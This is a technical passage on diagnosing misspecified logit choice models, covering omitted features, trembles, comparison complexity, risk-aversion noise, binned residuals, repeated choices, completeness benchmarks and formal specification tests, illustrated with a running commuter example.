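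Cramer's simulations show the same pattern. He generated samples of 3,000 choices in which two independent features and the noise had equal variance, then left one feature out. The formula predicts that this multiplies the remaining coefficient by about 0.70. Over 100 repetitions, the coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.66 when the omitted feature was normally distributed, and to 0.61 when it took two equally likely values. For four other distributions, it fell to between 0.68 and 0.70. He concludes that the shape of the noise usually changes the result by only a few percent, but his omitted features were weaker than z in the running example.

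He also finds that omitting the second feature hardly changes the average effect of the remaining feature on choice probabilities. In the normal case, the effect was 0.129 with and without the second feature. In the running example, the fitted model correctly predicts that being faster raises a train's share by about 50 percentage points on average. The ratios between the remaining coefficients also stay the same in this setting, so the omission may matter little to an analyst who wants the price of ten minutes or a forecast for the same mix of mornings.

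The forecast goes wrong when the mix of rainy and dry mornings changes. In a month without rain, the first commuter will take the train on 99.75% of the mornings when it is faster, but the fitted model still predicts 75%. Common checks may not reveal the problem beforehand. Horowitz's *Testing the Specifications of Random Utility Models* reports numerical studies in which misspecified logit models produced correct signs, correct coefficient ratios and good t-statistics, but badly wrong choice probabilities. Horowitz notes that many analysts check only the signs, ratios and t-statistics.

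If z is related to x, the estimate can rise or fall. When dry weather and a faster train coincide on 80% of mornings, the fitted β includes part of the effect of z and is 2.18. When they coincide on only 20%, it is 0.40. When they coincide on 95%, it is 3.57, which is above the true value. So a wrong utility function usually lowers the fitted β, but a high estimate does not prove that the function is right.

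Wrong weights can have the same effect as a missing feature. Suppose the analyst records the weather and assumes that everyone values x and z equally, but one commuter cares only about x, with a coefficient of 3. When x and z agree, her log odds are 3 and the modelled gap is 2. When they disagree, the model predicts even odds whatever β is, so those mornings cannot affect the estimate. Her estimated β is therefore 1.5, half that of someone who responds to x just as strongly but has the assumed tastes. In this way, a hierarchical model with shared weights makes a difference in taste look like a difference in rationality.

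An analyst who is unsure whether a feature matters should include it. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* concludes that adding superfluous features leaves the estimated coefficients on the relevant ones consistent, meaning that they still approach the true values as the data grow, while omitting a relevant feature can change them. In a small sample, however, each extra feature makes the estimates less precise.

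### What robust standard errors can repair

Many statisticians recommend sandwich standard errors as the default because they have little downside and agree with the usual standard errors in large samples if the model is correct. Breheny contrasts this advice with an objection from David Freedman, who could not see why anyone should care about the variance of an estimator of the wrong parameter.

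Freedman's objection is hard to answer for choice models. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, simulated people who each had a personal leaning towards one option, then fitted a logit model that ignored these leanings. He built intervals meant to contain the true coefficient in 80% of samples. With two options and a moderate spread of leanings, the usual intervals for one of the coefficients performed as follows.

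| People in the sample | Usual intervals containing the true coefficient | Sandwich intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 46% |
| 500 | 33% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% |

The sandwich intervals contained the pseudo-true value 82% or 83% of the time, as expected in theory, but they were centred on that value rather than the true coefficient. The sandwich correction is still worth making when the same people choose repeatedly, because the usual standard errors can then be far too small even if the estimate is sound.

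Guggisberg also finds that, under conditions he considers easy to satisfy, a misspecified logit still gets the sign of a coefficient right in large samples and can test whether the coefficient is zero. It can therefore show that people respond to price, even if it can't be used to judge how reliably they do so.

### Slips and hard comparisons

The utility function can be right and β still come out low because the noise does not follow the logit rule. For example, people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer. A tremble model allows for this by assuming that on a share τ of occasions the person picks at random:

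P(a) = (1 − τ) × [logit probability of a] + τ/2.

Suppose someone has β = 3, picks at random 10% of the time, and faces utility gaps of 1 and 3 equally often. She chooses the better option 90.7% of the time at the narrow gap and 95.0% at the wide one. An analyst who fits a logit model without these random picks, or trembles, gets a β of about 1.40. Under the logit rule with β = 3, she would make about one mistake in 8,000 choices at the wide gap, but she actually makes one in 20. The model can fit these mistakes only with a lower β, which makes its predicted accuracy at the narrow gap much too low. The sandwich standard error is about a third larger than the usual one here, which hints that something is wrong.

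To estimate τ, an analyst should include some questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between $10 and $5 with nothing else different, because errors on these are almost all trembles. If every question has the same gap in utility, either τ or β can explain the error rate equally well.

Noise can also depend on how hard two options are to compare. According to Si's *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt studied this by asking people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, instead of which one they preferred. The question has a correct answer, so a high error rate, after allowing for the difference in expected value, indicates a hard comparison. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) reports that the most important ingredient in the complexity indices they built from such data was how much the two lotteries' payoffs differed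 state by state.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, extend the idea to goods with several attributes and to payments over time. In their model, the probability of choosing the better option depends on the ratio of the options' utility gap to their dissimilarity. For goods, dissimilarity is the sum of the absolute differences in utility on each attribute. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute.

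They compare an option scoring 3, 15 and 5 on three equally weighted attributes with two alternatives, one scoring 10, 7 and 9 and the other 3, 14 and 9. Both alternatives score 3 more in total. The first differs from the original option by 7, 8 and 4, which add up to a dissimilarity of 19, so its ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. The second differs by 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 5, so its ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

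A logit model must give the better option the same probability in both comparisons. In Shubatt and Yang's model, if there are no trembles and the probability of choosing the better option rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 with the ratio, people choose it 58% of the time in the first comparison and 80% in the second. A logit analyst would estimate a β of 0.11 from the first comparison alone and 0.46 from the second alone. Two surveys of the same people can therefore give very different values of β because one has harder questions.

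Shubatt and Yang tested the model on large sets of choices between two options. People were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer to a repeated question at the highest level of difficulty than at the lowest. The model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods, and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments. Adding their account of noise to leading models of choice between lotteries and between delayed payments improved predictions by 10 to 22%. It also ruled out more possible behaviour than those models do, so flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

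Si objects to inferring how hard a comparison is from the pooled choices of many people. In an earlier snack experiment, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. Adding the log odds of the first two predicts 88% for the third. The observed figure could be lower because KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, but the same figures could arise without anyone hesitating or making a mistake, if 39% of people always put fruit snacks first and nearly everyone else puts KitKat first and fruit snacks last. In both data sets that Si re-examined, on snacks and on judgements of image similarity, differences between people explained the pattern better than difficulty did.

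This objection is weaker against Shubatt and Yang's results on repeated questions, because differences in taste between people cannot make one person contradict herself. Shubatt and Yang also report that such differences cannot fully explain their findings. An analyst fitting a logit model to pooled data with one choice per person should seriously consider Si's alternative before adding a difficulty term.

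### Noise in models of risk

Studies of risk often estimate β together with a curvature parameter r for the utility of money. A common utility function is u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r), with ln x at r = 1. A person with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. The standard model puts the expected utility of each lottery into the logit rule.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that this can go wrong, because the predicted probability of taking the safer option can rise and then fall as r rises. Their work extended earlier criticism by Nathaniel Wilcox. For example, suppose a person chooses between a sure $40 and a lottery with an equal chance of paying $100 or $10. The middle column below applies β = 10 to the difference in expected utility, and the last column applies β = 0.1 per dollar to the difference in certainty equivalents.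 A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the person finds as good as the lottery.

| r | Takes the sure $40 (expected utility) | Takes the sure $40 (certainty equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 42% |
| 1 | 91% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |

In the expected-utility column, a person with r = 3 strongly dislikes the gamble, yet the model gives her about an even chance of taking it. This happens because of the units problem from the previous section. Raising r also shrinks the numbers that u assigns to these payoffs, so the same β implies much noisier choices. A person with r = 0.65 takes the sure $40 about 58% of the time, almost as often as one with r = 2, so an analyst who sees a choice rate near that level cannot tell which of them she is observing.

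Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of the expected-utility version but think the critics demand too much of other models. They start with a risky lottery and add a small fair gamble to its best outcomes only. An extremely risk-averse person looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, which has not changed, so she barely minds the addition. A moderately cautious person minds more. The probability of choosing the safer lottery can therefore reasonably fall at very high r, and the mistake is using such a pair of lotteries to measure risk aversion.

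They require the probability to rise steadily with risk aversion only where the strength of the preference, measured in money, does too. Certainty equivalents meet this weaker standard when one option is a sure sum, as in the table. For choices between two risky lotteries, they meet it only with a different utility function, constant absolute risk aversion. With the function used above, Keffert and Schweizer find drastic failures for some lotteries that experimenters commonly use. Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is to make r itself random, so that a person's risk aversion varies from choice to choice. This avoids the problem, but choices in such a model depend only on which option the person prefers, not on how strongly.

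The practical damage depends on whether the model assigns everyone the same β. Keffert and Schweizer re-estimated individual risk aversion, r, from an earlier experiment. When they forced the expected-utility model to use one noise level for everyone, the estimates of r fell in a narrow range. When they gave each person her own noise level, the estimates mostly agreed with those from better-behaved models. An analyst who cannot avoid the expected-utility model should at least let β vary between people.

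Assuming that everyone has the same β, or ignoring noise altogether, can also make carelessness look like risk aversion. Experimenters often show people a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier option and count the safe choices. Suppose a risk-neutral person should choose the safe option in three rows but answers 40% of the rows at random. She will choose it 3.8 times on average and look risk-averse. On a list where she should choose it in seven rows, the same carelessness gives an average of 6.2, and she looks risk-seeking.

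Ola Andersson and co-authors tested this in a 2016 article on the reported link between low cognitive ability and risk aversion. They changed the lists so that random answers pushed the count in different directions, and this produced both negative and positive correlations between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They concluded that ability was related to noise, not to attitudes to risk. A single list could not have shown this, so an analyst should use at least two lists that random answers would bias in opposite directions.

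Shubatt and Yang found a similar reversal in how people value lotteries. Their model predicts that when a lottery is hard to compare with the sums on a price list, valuations drift towards the middle of the list. People then seem to overweight small probabilities of winning and underweight large ones, a pattern many economists explain as a fixed feature of preferences. When participants instead stated what probability of winning would make a lottery as good as a given sure sum, the pattern reversed. An analyst who built the first pattern into the utility function would mispredict the second, which would lower her estimate of β.

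## Checking residuals, repeated choices and a flexible benchmark

In the previous section, two commuters had the same β of 1.09 in a model that included only which vehicle was faster, x. The first commuter also cares about the weather, z, while the second ignores it and chooses less reliably. An analyst can often tell such people apart with three informal checks. She can start with binned residuals, which need no new choices. She can then look at repeated choices, which work even if she has no record of the weather, though she may have to collect them. Finally, she can compare the model with a more flexible predictor, which usually takes the most data.

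### Binned residuals

A single residual is almost useless for checking a model. If a model gives the train a probability of 0.75, the residual is 0.25 when the person takes the train and −0.75 when she doesn't, even if the model is correct. The analyst therefore sorts the choices into groups, or bins, and averages the residuals in each one. If the model is correct, every average should be close to zero.

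Say she has 1,000 mornings from the first commuter, 250 for each combination of x and z.

| Mornings | Share taking the train | Fitted probability | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train faster, all weather | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0 |
| Train faster, dry | 0.9975 | 0.749 | +0.25 |
| Train faster, wet | 0.5 | 0.749 | −0.25 |
| Bus faster, all weather | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0 |
| Bus faster, dry | 0.5 | 0.251 | +0.25 |
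| Bus faster, wet | 0.0025 | 0.251 | −0.25 |

With 250 choices in a group, chance typically moves the average residual by about 0.03, so an average of 0.25 is far too large to be luck. For the second commuter, all six averages would be close to zero.

The two zeros in the table are not evidence for the model, because maximum likelihood produces them whether or not the weather matters. A model can look perfectly calibrated on its own features and still be wrong, so the analyst has to split the residuals by something the model leaves out, such as the weather, the day of the week, an option's position on the screen, or how many choices the person has already made.

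Splitting the residuals by a feature already in the model can still reveal a wrong functional form if the feature takes many values. For example, if people mind a $5 increase more at $10 than at $100, a model with a linear price effect will tend to have residuals of one sign at mid-range prices and the opposite sign at low and high prices.

For features like price, the analyst must also decide how many bins to use. More bins show finer detail but make each average noisier, especially for options people rarely choose. Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, finds that ten bins are enough for most plots and suggests trying more and fewer to see whether the conclusion changes.

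Another common plot, the reliability plot, groups choices into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the option was chosen. It helps find predictions that are generally too extreme or not extreme enough. However, the model fitted to the first commuter's choices would pass perfectly, because it predicts only two probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, and she takes the train on 25% and 75% of the corresponding mornings.

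### Simulating choices from the fitted model

To judge whether a gap is too large to be chance, the analyst can simulate choices from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. She picks a statistic, such as the number of train rides on wet mornings when the train was faster. To allow for uncertainty about β, she draws a value from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation. She uses that value to calculate the probability of taking the train each morning, simulates a choice for each, and counts the train rides on the wet mornings when the train was faster. She repeats this a thousand times, drawing a new β each time, and sees where the real count falls among the simulated ones.

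For the first commuter, the fitted model predicts about 187 train rides on those 250 mornings. Nearly all the simulated counts fall between 165 and 210, but the real count is about 125.

A poorly chosen statistic can't reveal the problem. The log-likelihood of the x-only model depends only on how often the commuter took the faster vehicle, and the fit reproduces that number, so the log-likelihood of the real data falls near the middle of those from the simulated data. The total number of train rides matches too. Brathwaite gives a similar warning about larger models, since a logit with a separate constant for all but one of the options always reproduces each option's overall share.

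He tried the method on David Brownstone and Kenneth Train's well-known model of the vehicles households would choose, which was based on a survey of 4,654 households. The model looked good by the usual standards, since almost all of its coefficients were statistically significant and none had an obviously wrong sign. But five of his seven kinds of plot showed a poor fit. In one, 835 households chose a regular car that cost two cents a mile to run, more than in 96% of the simulated data sets. With so many plots, that result alone would be weak evidence. The plot of prices for sport utility vehicles is more convincing, because the real curve lay at or beyond the edge of the simulated ones over most of the price range.

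Most tests in this field compare one model with another, and Brathwaite objects that both may be wrong. Simulation avoids this problem by comparing the model directly with the data. It also lets the analyst check features that no candidate model contains. To guard against false alarms, she should search for patterns in one part of the data and check whether they hold in the rest.

### Asking the same question twice

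If the analyst has no record of the weather, she can't split the residuals by it. She can instead ask the commuter to choose twice on the same morning, say ten minutes apart, while the weather and the travel times stay the same.

If two answers are independent, someone who takes the train with probability p will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the second commuter, p is 0.749 or 0.251, so she repeats her answer 62% of the time. The first commuter repeats hers over 99% of the time when x and z point the same way and 50% of the time when they conflict, for an average of 75%. The fitted model predicts 62% for both commuters.

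The analyst needs about 113 repeated pairs to detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% level if she treats the 62% as known. She can reasonably do that if she has already fitted the model to 1,000 mornings. If the 226 answers are all the data she has, the 62% is uncertain and she needs more pairs.

Repeated choices also show how much the model is missing. If its probabilities are right on average, then

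agreement = agreement the model predicts + 2 × V,

where V is the variance of the true choice probability among situations that the model treats as identical. Here the difference in agreement is about 0.124, so V is 0.062, and its square root is 0.25. This is the same gap that the residuals showed, but the analyst has found it without knowing anything about the weather.

This check works only if the omitted feature is the same in both choices. If the analyst compares a Monday and a Thursday when the train was faster, the weather may have differed between the two days. Agreement will then be about 62% for both commuters, and the check will miss the problem. The feature is easier to hold fixed when it belongs to the options themselves. For example, two chatbot answers have the same length and tone each time someone compares them, whether or not the analyst has measured either.

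### Other reasons for high agreement

People may remember their first answer and repeat it. If the second commuter does this a third of the time and chooses afresh otherwise, her agreement also rises to 75%. The analyst can reduce such recall by leaving more time between repeats and asking other questions in between. The analyst should also swap the positions of the options in some repeats, because otherwise someone who always picks the left-hand option will look highly consistent.

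Differences between people cause the same problem in pooled data. Suppose 75% of people always take the train and 25% always take the bus. A model that gives everyone the same 75% probability of taking the train predicts that 62.5% of repeated choices will agree, but all of them will agree. The analyst should therefore calculate the expected agreement from each person's own parameters, using a hierarchical model if there are few choices per person.

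Stable biases also raise agreement. Carla will probably still overestimate a short delay ten minutes later, so high agreement cannot show whether the model is missing a preference or a mistake.

It also doesn't always mean that the utility function is wrong. Someone might never make a mistake on easy comparisons and guess on hard ones. If the model treats the two kinds alike, her choices and her agreement will look almost exactly like the first commuter's. Shubatt and Yang found that people tended to take longer and feel less sure on the comparisons where they contradicted themselves most. An analyst who records response times and confidence can use them to look for this pattern.

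However β varies with the difficulty of a choice, a person with the assumed utility function never picks the lower-rated option more than half the time. So if she has picked it once, the chance that she picks it again on an independent repeat is at most 50%. For the second commuter the chance is 25%. For Bea, who always takes the bus in the rain although the model rates the train higher, it is 100%, which no amount of noise can explain. For the first commuter it is just under 50%, because she is torn on the mornings when x and z conflict, so the analyst would still need the weather record.

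### Errors in the reasoning before a choice

In the logit rule, noise enters when a person chooses among options she has already valued. Some neuroscientists think much of the variability arises earlier, while people are working out what the evidence means. Behaviour varies from trial to trial even when experimenters keep the stimulus as constant as possible, and many models attribute this to noise in the brain. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) propose that suboptimal inference, or drawing conclusions from the evidence in the wrong way, is another major source of this variability.

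A wrong method can produce choices that look random, for example by overreacting to details that differ between trials and that the experimenter ignores. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* distinguishes this oversensitivity from intrinsic noise, although both make answers vary across repeats of the same problem. It also distinguishes both from bias, which shifts answers consistently in one direction.

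Other researchers think the inference is noisy. A note from the Drugowitsch Lab (2016) describes a study that identified inference as the main source of variability, whereas earlier reports had focused on noise in the senses or in the selection of an action. Findling et al. (2019) reported that most choices that failed to maximise expected value in their learning tasks came from noise in how people updated the values, not from deliberate exploration. But *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) found that variability in the decision process mattered too, alongside noisy estimates of what to expect beforehand. There is good evidence that noise at the moment of choice does not explain all the variability, but less agreement about how much it does explain.

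This affects both the repeat check and β itself. Suppose an experimenter shows a cloud of moving dots twice, with the same settings but new dot positions. A person who consistently misreads certain arrangements may answer differently the second time, and the check will count this as noise. If the second cloud is an exact copy, she will tend to make the same mistake, and the check will count it as systematic. Exact copies are therefore better for finding wrong inference.

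When inference is noisy, β can depend on how much evidence a person combines. If each piece adds an independent error of the same size, someone who adds up eight pieces has twice as much noise as someone who adds up two, and about half the β, even if both are equally careful. These studies mostly used simple laboratory tasks, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to choosing a train or comparing two essays.

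### Completeness

Even a perfect model of the second commuter would mispredict a quarter of her choices. The analyst can't judge a model by its error alone, and needs to know how much better any model could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore define

completeness = (error of guessing − error of the model) / (error of guessing − lowest achievable error).

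A model that does no better than guessing scores 0%, and one that predicts as well as possible from the recorded features scores 100%. Log loss is a sensible measure of error for choices. It is the average of −ln of the probability the model gave to the chosen option. If the analyst now has the weather record, different measures of error give very different results for the first commuter.

| Measure of error | Guessing | Model with x only | Best prediction from x and z | Completeness |
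|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.355 | 38% |
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.126 | 50% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 0.500 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 100% |

For the second commuter, all three measures are 100%. The last row shows why counting correct predictions is a poor way to look for misspecification. When x and z conflict, the first commuter is equally likely to take either vehicle, so knowing the weather never improves the best single guess, though it does improve the predicted probabilities, which matter for β. An analyst who reports only accuracy would conclude that nothing is missing from the model.

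The lowest achievable error depends on which features she has recorded. If she had not recorded the weather, the best possible prediction would use x alone. The fitted model already makes that prediction, so completeness would be 100% for both commuters. Fudenberg and colleagues note that past prices are only a small part of what moves a stock, so even the best predictions from them are poor, while the positions and masses of the planets are nearly enough to predict their motion.

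Low completeness is therefore easier to interpret than high completeness. It means that the model makes poor use of the available features. When completeness is high, the remaining error may be real noise, or it may come from a feature that nobody recorded. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of risk, was 95% complete at predicting how people value lotteries, despite a large average error. The best model of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. Much better predictions of lottery valuations would thus require new features, while predictions of the imitated sequences can still improve a lot with the existing ones.

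Repeated choices let the analyst estimate the lowest achievable squared error even without recording every relevant feature, because that error equals half the rate at which a person contradicts herself. The first commuter contradicts herself on about 25% of repeats, which gives 0.126, the same figure as in the table. The analyst can therefore learn that the model is only 50% complete without recording the weather, though the same problems with memory apply.

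### Estimating the lowest achievable error

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate this error with a method they call table lookup, which predicts the average past outcome for each combination of features. They use tenfold cross-validation so that overfitting does not make the error look too low. They divide the observations into ten parts, fit the table to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the analyst needs to cross-validate the model's own error as well as the lowest achievable one.

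Table lookup works well with 1,000 mornings and four combinations of x and z. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 combinations, so many would have one observation or none. The analyst can instead use a machine-learning algorithm that pools information from similar situations. If the algorithm has too little data, however, it will predict worse than the best possible method and make the choice model look more complete than it is. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that economic models were nearly complete in several comparisons of this kind but predicted much worse than the algorithms in others. It adds that, with more data, the algorithms might still predict better than a model that looks nearly complete. The analyst can check by training the algorithm on a quarter, half and all of her data. If its error is still falling when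 she uses all the data, her estimate of completeness is probably too high.

A model can also reach high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends also reporting the model's restrictiveness, which measures how badly it fits invented data. A model that fits real choices well but invented ones badly has captured something about how people choose.

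In a 2021 paper, Joshua Peterson and co-authors collected choices for about 10,000 pairs of gambles and compared established theories with neural networks, which can learn almost any pattern from enough examples. Networks that rated each gamble separately predicted choices better than expected utility theory or prospect theory, and a network that could judge each gamble in light of the other did better still. In an ordinary logit model, a gamble's utility cannot depend on the other gamble, so an analyst who fitted one to these choices would treat part of this dependence as noise, which would affect the estimate of β.

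### Using the benchmark to find what is missing

Completeness measures how much a model misses but doesn't identify what it misses. To find out, researchers usually inspect the choices with the largest residuals, but in a very large data set many of these residuals are due to chance. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) suggests comparing the model's predictions with those of a flexible predictor instead of with the data. If the predictor gets a choice right and the model gets it wrong, the choice was predictable and the model should have captured it.

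Write f for the true average response, g for the choice model, and y for the observed response, which equals f plus noise. Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise variance.

The noise obscures the part the analyst wants, f − g. If she replaces y with a neural network's predictions, the network's errors take the place of the noise. This helps once those errors are smaller than the noise. Nobody can observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once the network predicted better than the choice model.

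Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. Their choice model was a logit that gave each kind of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. In the dilemma with the largest ordinary residual, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network predicted 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people made that choice. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but sampling error with 649 answers could not produce it, so a fault in the data seems more likely. Either way, changing the model to fit it would have been a mistake.

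By comparing the model with the network, the researchers found a more useful error. When a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally, the model often predicted that most people would kill the human. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 70% would do so, the network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The model's penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, then repeated the process for other errors. After four rounds, the model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

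That gain is small, and a misspecified model can still predict accurately, as the first commuter shows. The follow-up experiments are more persuasive. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and tested three of the patterns on new participants. One was that people protect criminals less than other humans when the alternative is a dog, and participants did save criminals 11% to 28% less often. Ten of the twelve comparisons for the second pattern, about children who cross illegally, came out as predicted, as did all eight for the third.

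### Borrowing a trained predictor

Analysts rarely have 15 million choices, but they may be able to use a predictor someone else has trained. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on over 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

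They then used Centaur to improve a model of a task in which people compare two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model had suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only when there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. The rule failed to predict some choices that Centaur predicted well. In these, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7. The data set had fewer than 100 participants, far too few for the researchers to train their own network.

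In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), a language model also inspects the errors and rewrites the choice model. After five rounds on the same task, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. These scores may be too favourable, because the language model received some of the choices on which the researchers then scored its formulas, and because the AIC penalises parameters but not a long search for the right formula. Scoring the formulas on new participants' choices would be a fairer test.

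*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can produce the same behaviour in entirely different ways. These are serious objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter little for its use as a benchmark, which only has to predict well.

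The criticism in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) matters more here. Centaur predicts each choice after seeing the person's earlier ones. In a task where the better of two options changes halfway through, a model that mostly repeats the last choice can predict most of the next ones without having learned anything about rewards. When the researchers let Centaur play such a task by itself, some runs never adapted to the change, and Centaur missed the main effect the task was designed to measure. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved much like people when it played a different task alone. A specialised model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data.

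An analyst should give the choice model and the benchmark the same information. If only the benchmark uses earlier choices, the choice model may look incomplete because it leaves out habits, even if its utility function is right. She should also check that the benchmark beats a simple specialised model on her own task. If it doesn't, it is too weak to show what a better model could achieve.

Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, predicts people's choices with a model that Google trained on artificial tables instead of language, leaving its parameters unchanged. The data come from 1,000 adults who filled in 26 lists of choices on topics such as risk, delayed payments and sharing money. For each kind of choice, the model received a person's answers to the other kinds, along with 100 other people's answers to the target question. Its average error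 was 17% lower than that of a forecast that gave everyone the typical answer. The advantage vanished when Aguiar shuffled the answers to the other kinds of choice between people, so it came from consistent differences between individuals.

Aguiar then added a logit model with a single utility rule for all 26 lists, and it kept 85% of the improvement. That share is similar to a completeness score, with the tabular model as the benchmark. It suggests that one rule can account for much of what is predictable across very different choices. But the rule uses features that the tabular model had already built from the raw answers, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary utility function of payoffs and delays would do as well. It also doesn't show how noisy the participants were, because he fixes the equivalent of β at 1 and scores only the most likely answer, which would be the same for any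 positive β.

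## Running formal specification tests and planning the sample size

An analyst who has a weather record can see from binned residuals that the first commuter is not simply careless. Most patterns in real data are fainter, so she needs a formal test to judge whether chance alone could have produced them. Each test is good at finding some errors and useless for others, so she should choose one based on the error she suspects.

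Many of these tests compare the fitted model with a larger one that contains it. The analyst must fit both models for a likelihood-ratio test. A Wald test requires fitting only the larger model and checks whether its extra parameters differ from the values that would reduce it to the smaller one. A Lagrange multiplier test requires fitting only the smaller model and checks whether the likelihood would rise if the extra parameters moved away from those values.

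### Missing terms

Suppose the analyst suspects that the weather matters. The null hypothesis is that the weather, z, has a coefficient of zero once x is in the model. She fits the model with x alone, multiplies each residual y − p by z, and adds up the results to get S = Σ z(y − p). If the weather is irrelevant, S should be close to zero. The Lagrange multiplier statistic is

LM = S² / [Σ z²p(1 − p) − (Σ xz p(1 − p))² / Σ x²p(1 − p)].

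The denominator is the variance of S, adjusted because fitting x has already removed any pattern in the residuals that follows x. If the null hypothesis is true, LM approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

For the first commuter's 1,000 mornings, S is about 249 and the denominator about 188, so LM is about 330. For the second commuter, who ignores the weather, LM averages about 1. About 21 mornings would give 80% power to detect the first commuter's response to the weather, whereas the analyst without a weather record needed 113 repeated pairs.

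She can test several terms at once with a regression. She divides each residual by √(p(1 − p)), multiplies every feature, old and new, by the same quantity, and regresses the rescaled residuals on the rescaled features. The explained sum of squares is the LM statistic, with one degree of freedom per added term. In 1987, McFadden proposed a regression method for choices among more than two options.

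The added term can be the square of a price, an option's position on the screen or the person's previous choice. Adding the fitted utility gap multiplied by a measure of difficulty tests whether β varies with difficulty, and adding the tram's travel time to the utility of the train tests IIA. An ordinary logit takes seconds to fit, so the analyst can also add the term, refit the model and use a likelihood-ratio test. Refitting also shows how much β changes. For the first commuter, it rises from 1.09 to 3.

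These tests find only what the analyst has thought of and recorded. A rejection also does not prove that the added feature is the cause. If trains are more crowded on wet mornings, for example, the weather term may be significant because the commuter dislikes crowds.

### Coefficients that vary

The sandwich standard error uses two quantities, J and V, which are equal on average if the model is correct. White's 1982 information matrix test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. In 1984, Andrew Chesher showed that it can be read as a test of whether coefficients vary between people.

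Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, derive the version for choices among several options. They take the squares and products of the residuals, subtract the values the model predicts for them, and check whether the differences are related to the squares and products of the features. With K options and L features of the person (counting the constant), the test has K(K − 1)L(L + 1)/4 degrees of freedom. That is 9 for three options and two features, and 60 for five options and three features.

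With two options and one choice per person, the test is weaker than it sounds. Because y is either 0 or 1,

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p),

so the squared residuals contain no information beyond the ordinary ones. Differences between people then show up only if they change the shape of the curve that relates choice probabilities to utility gaps. For the first commuter, V and J are exactly equal in the model with x alone, and the test cannot detect the missing weather. Amengual and colleagues make a related point about models whose only features are a full set of categories, for which the test cannot be computed at all.

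The test is more useful if each person chooses several times and the analyst calculates V by person, as for the sandwich standard error. If some people consistently favour the train and others the bus, each person's residuals tend to have the same sign, which makes V larger than J.

It can also detect trembles. In the earlier example of someone who picks at random 10% of the time, it would have about 80% power to reject a plain logit model after 130 choices.

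Its main weakness is false alarms. The simplest way to compute it, from a regression of a column of ones on the test terms and the slopes of the log-likelihood, rejects correct models far too often in small samples. Amengual and colleagues recommend a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the model and calculate the test statistic.
2. Simulate a new set of choices from the fitted model, keeping the features the same.
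3. Refit the model to the simulated choices and recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 99 times.
5. Reject the model if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

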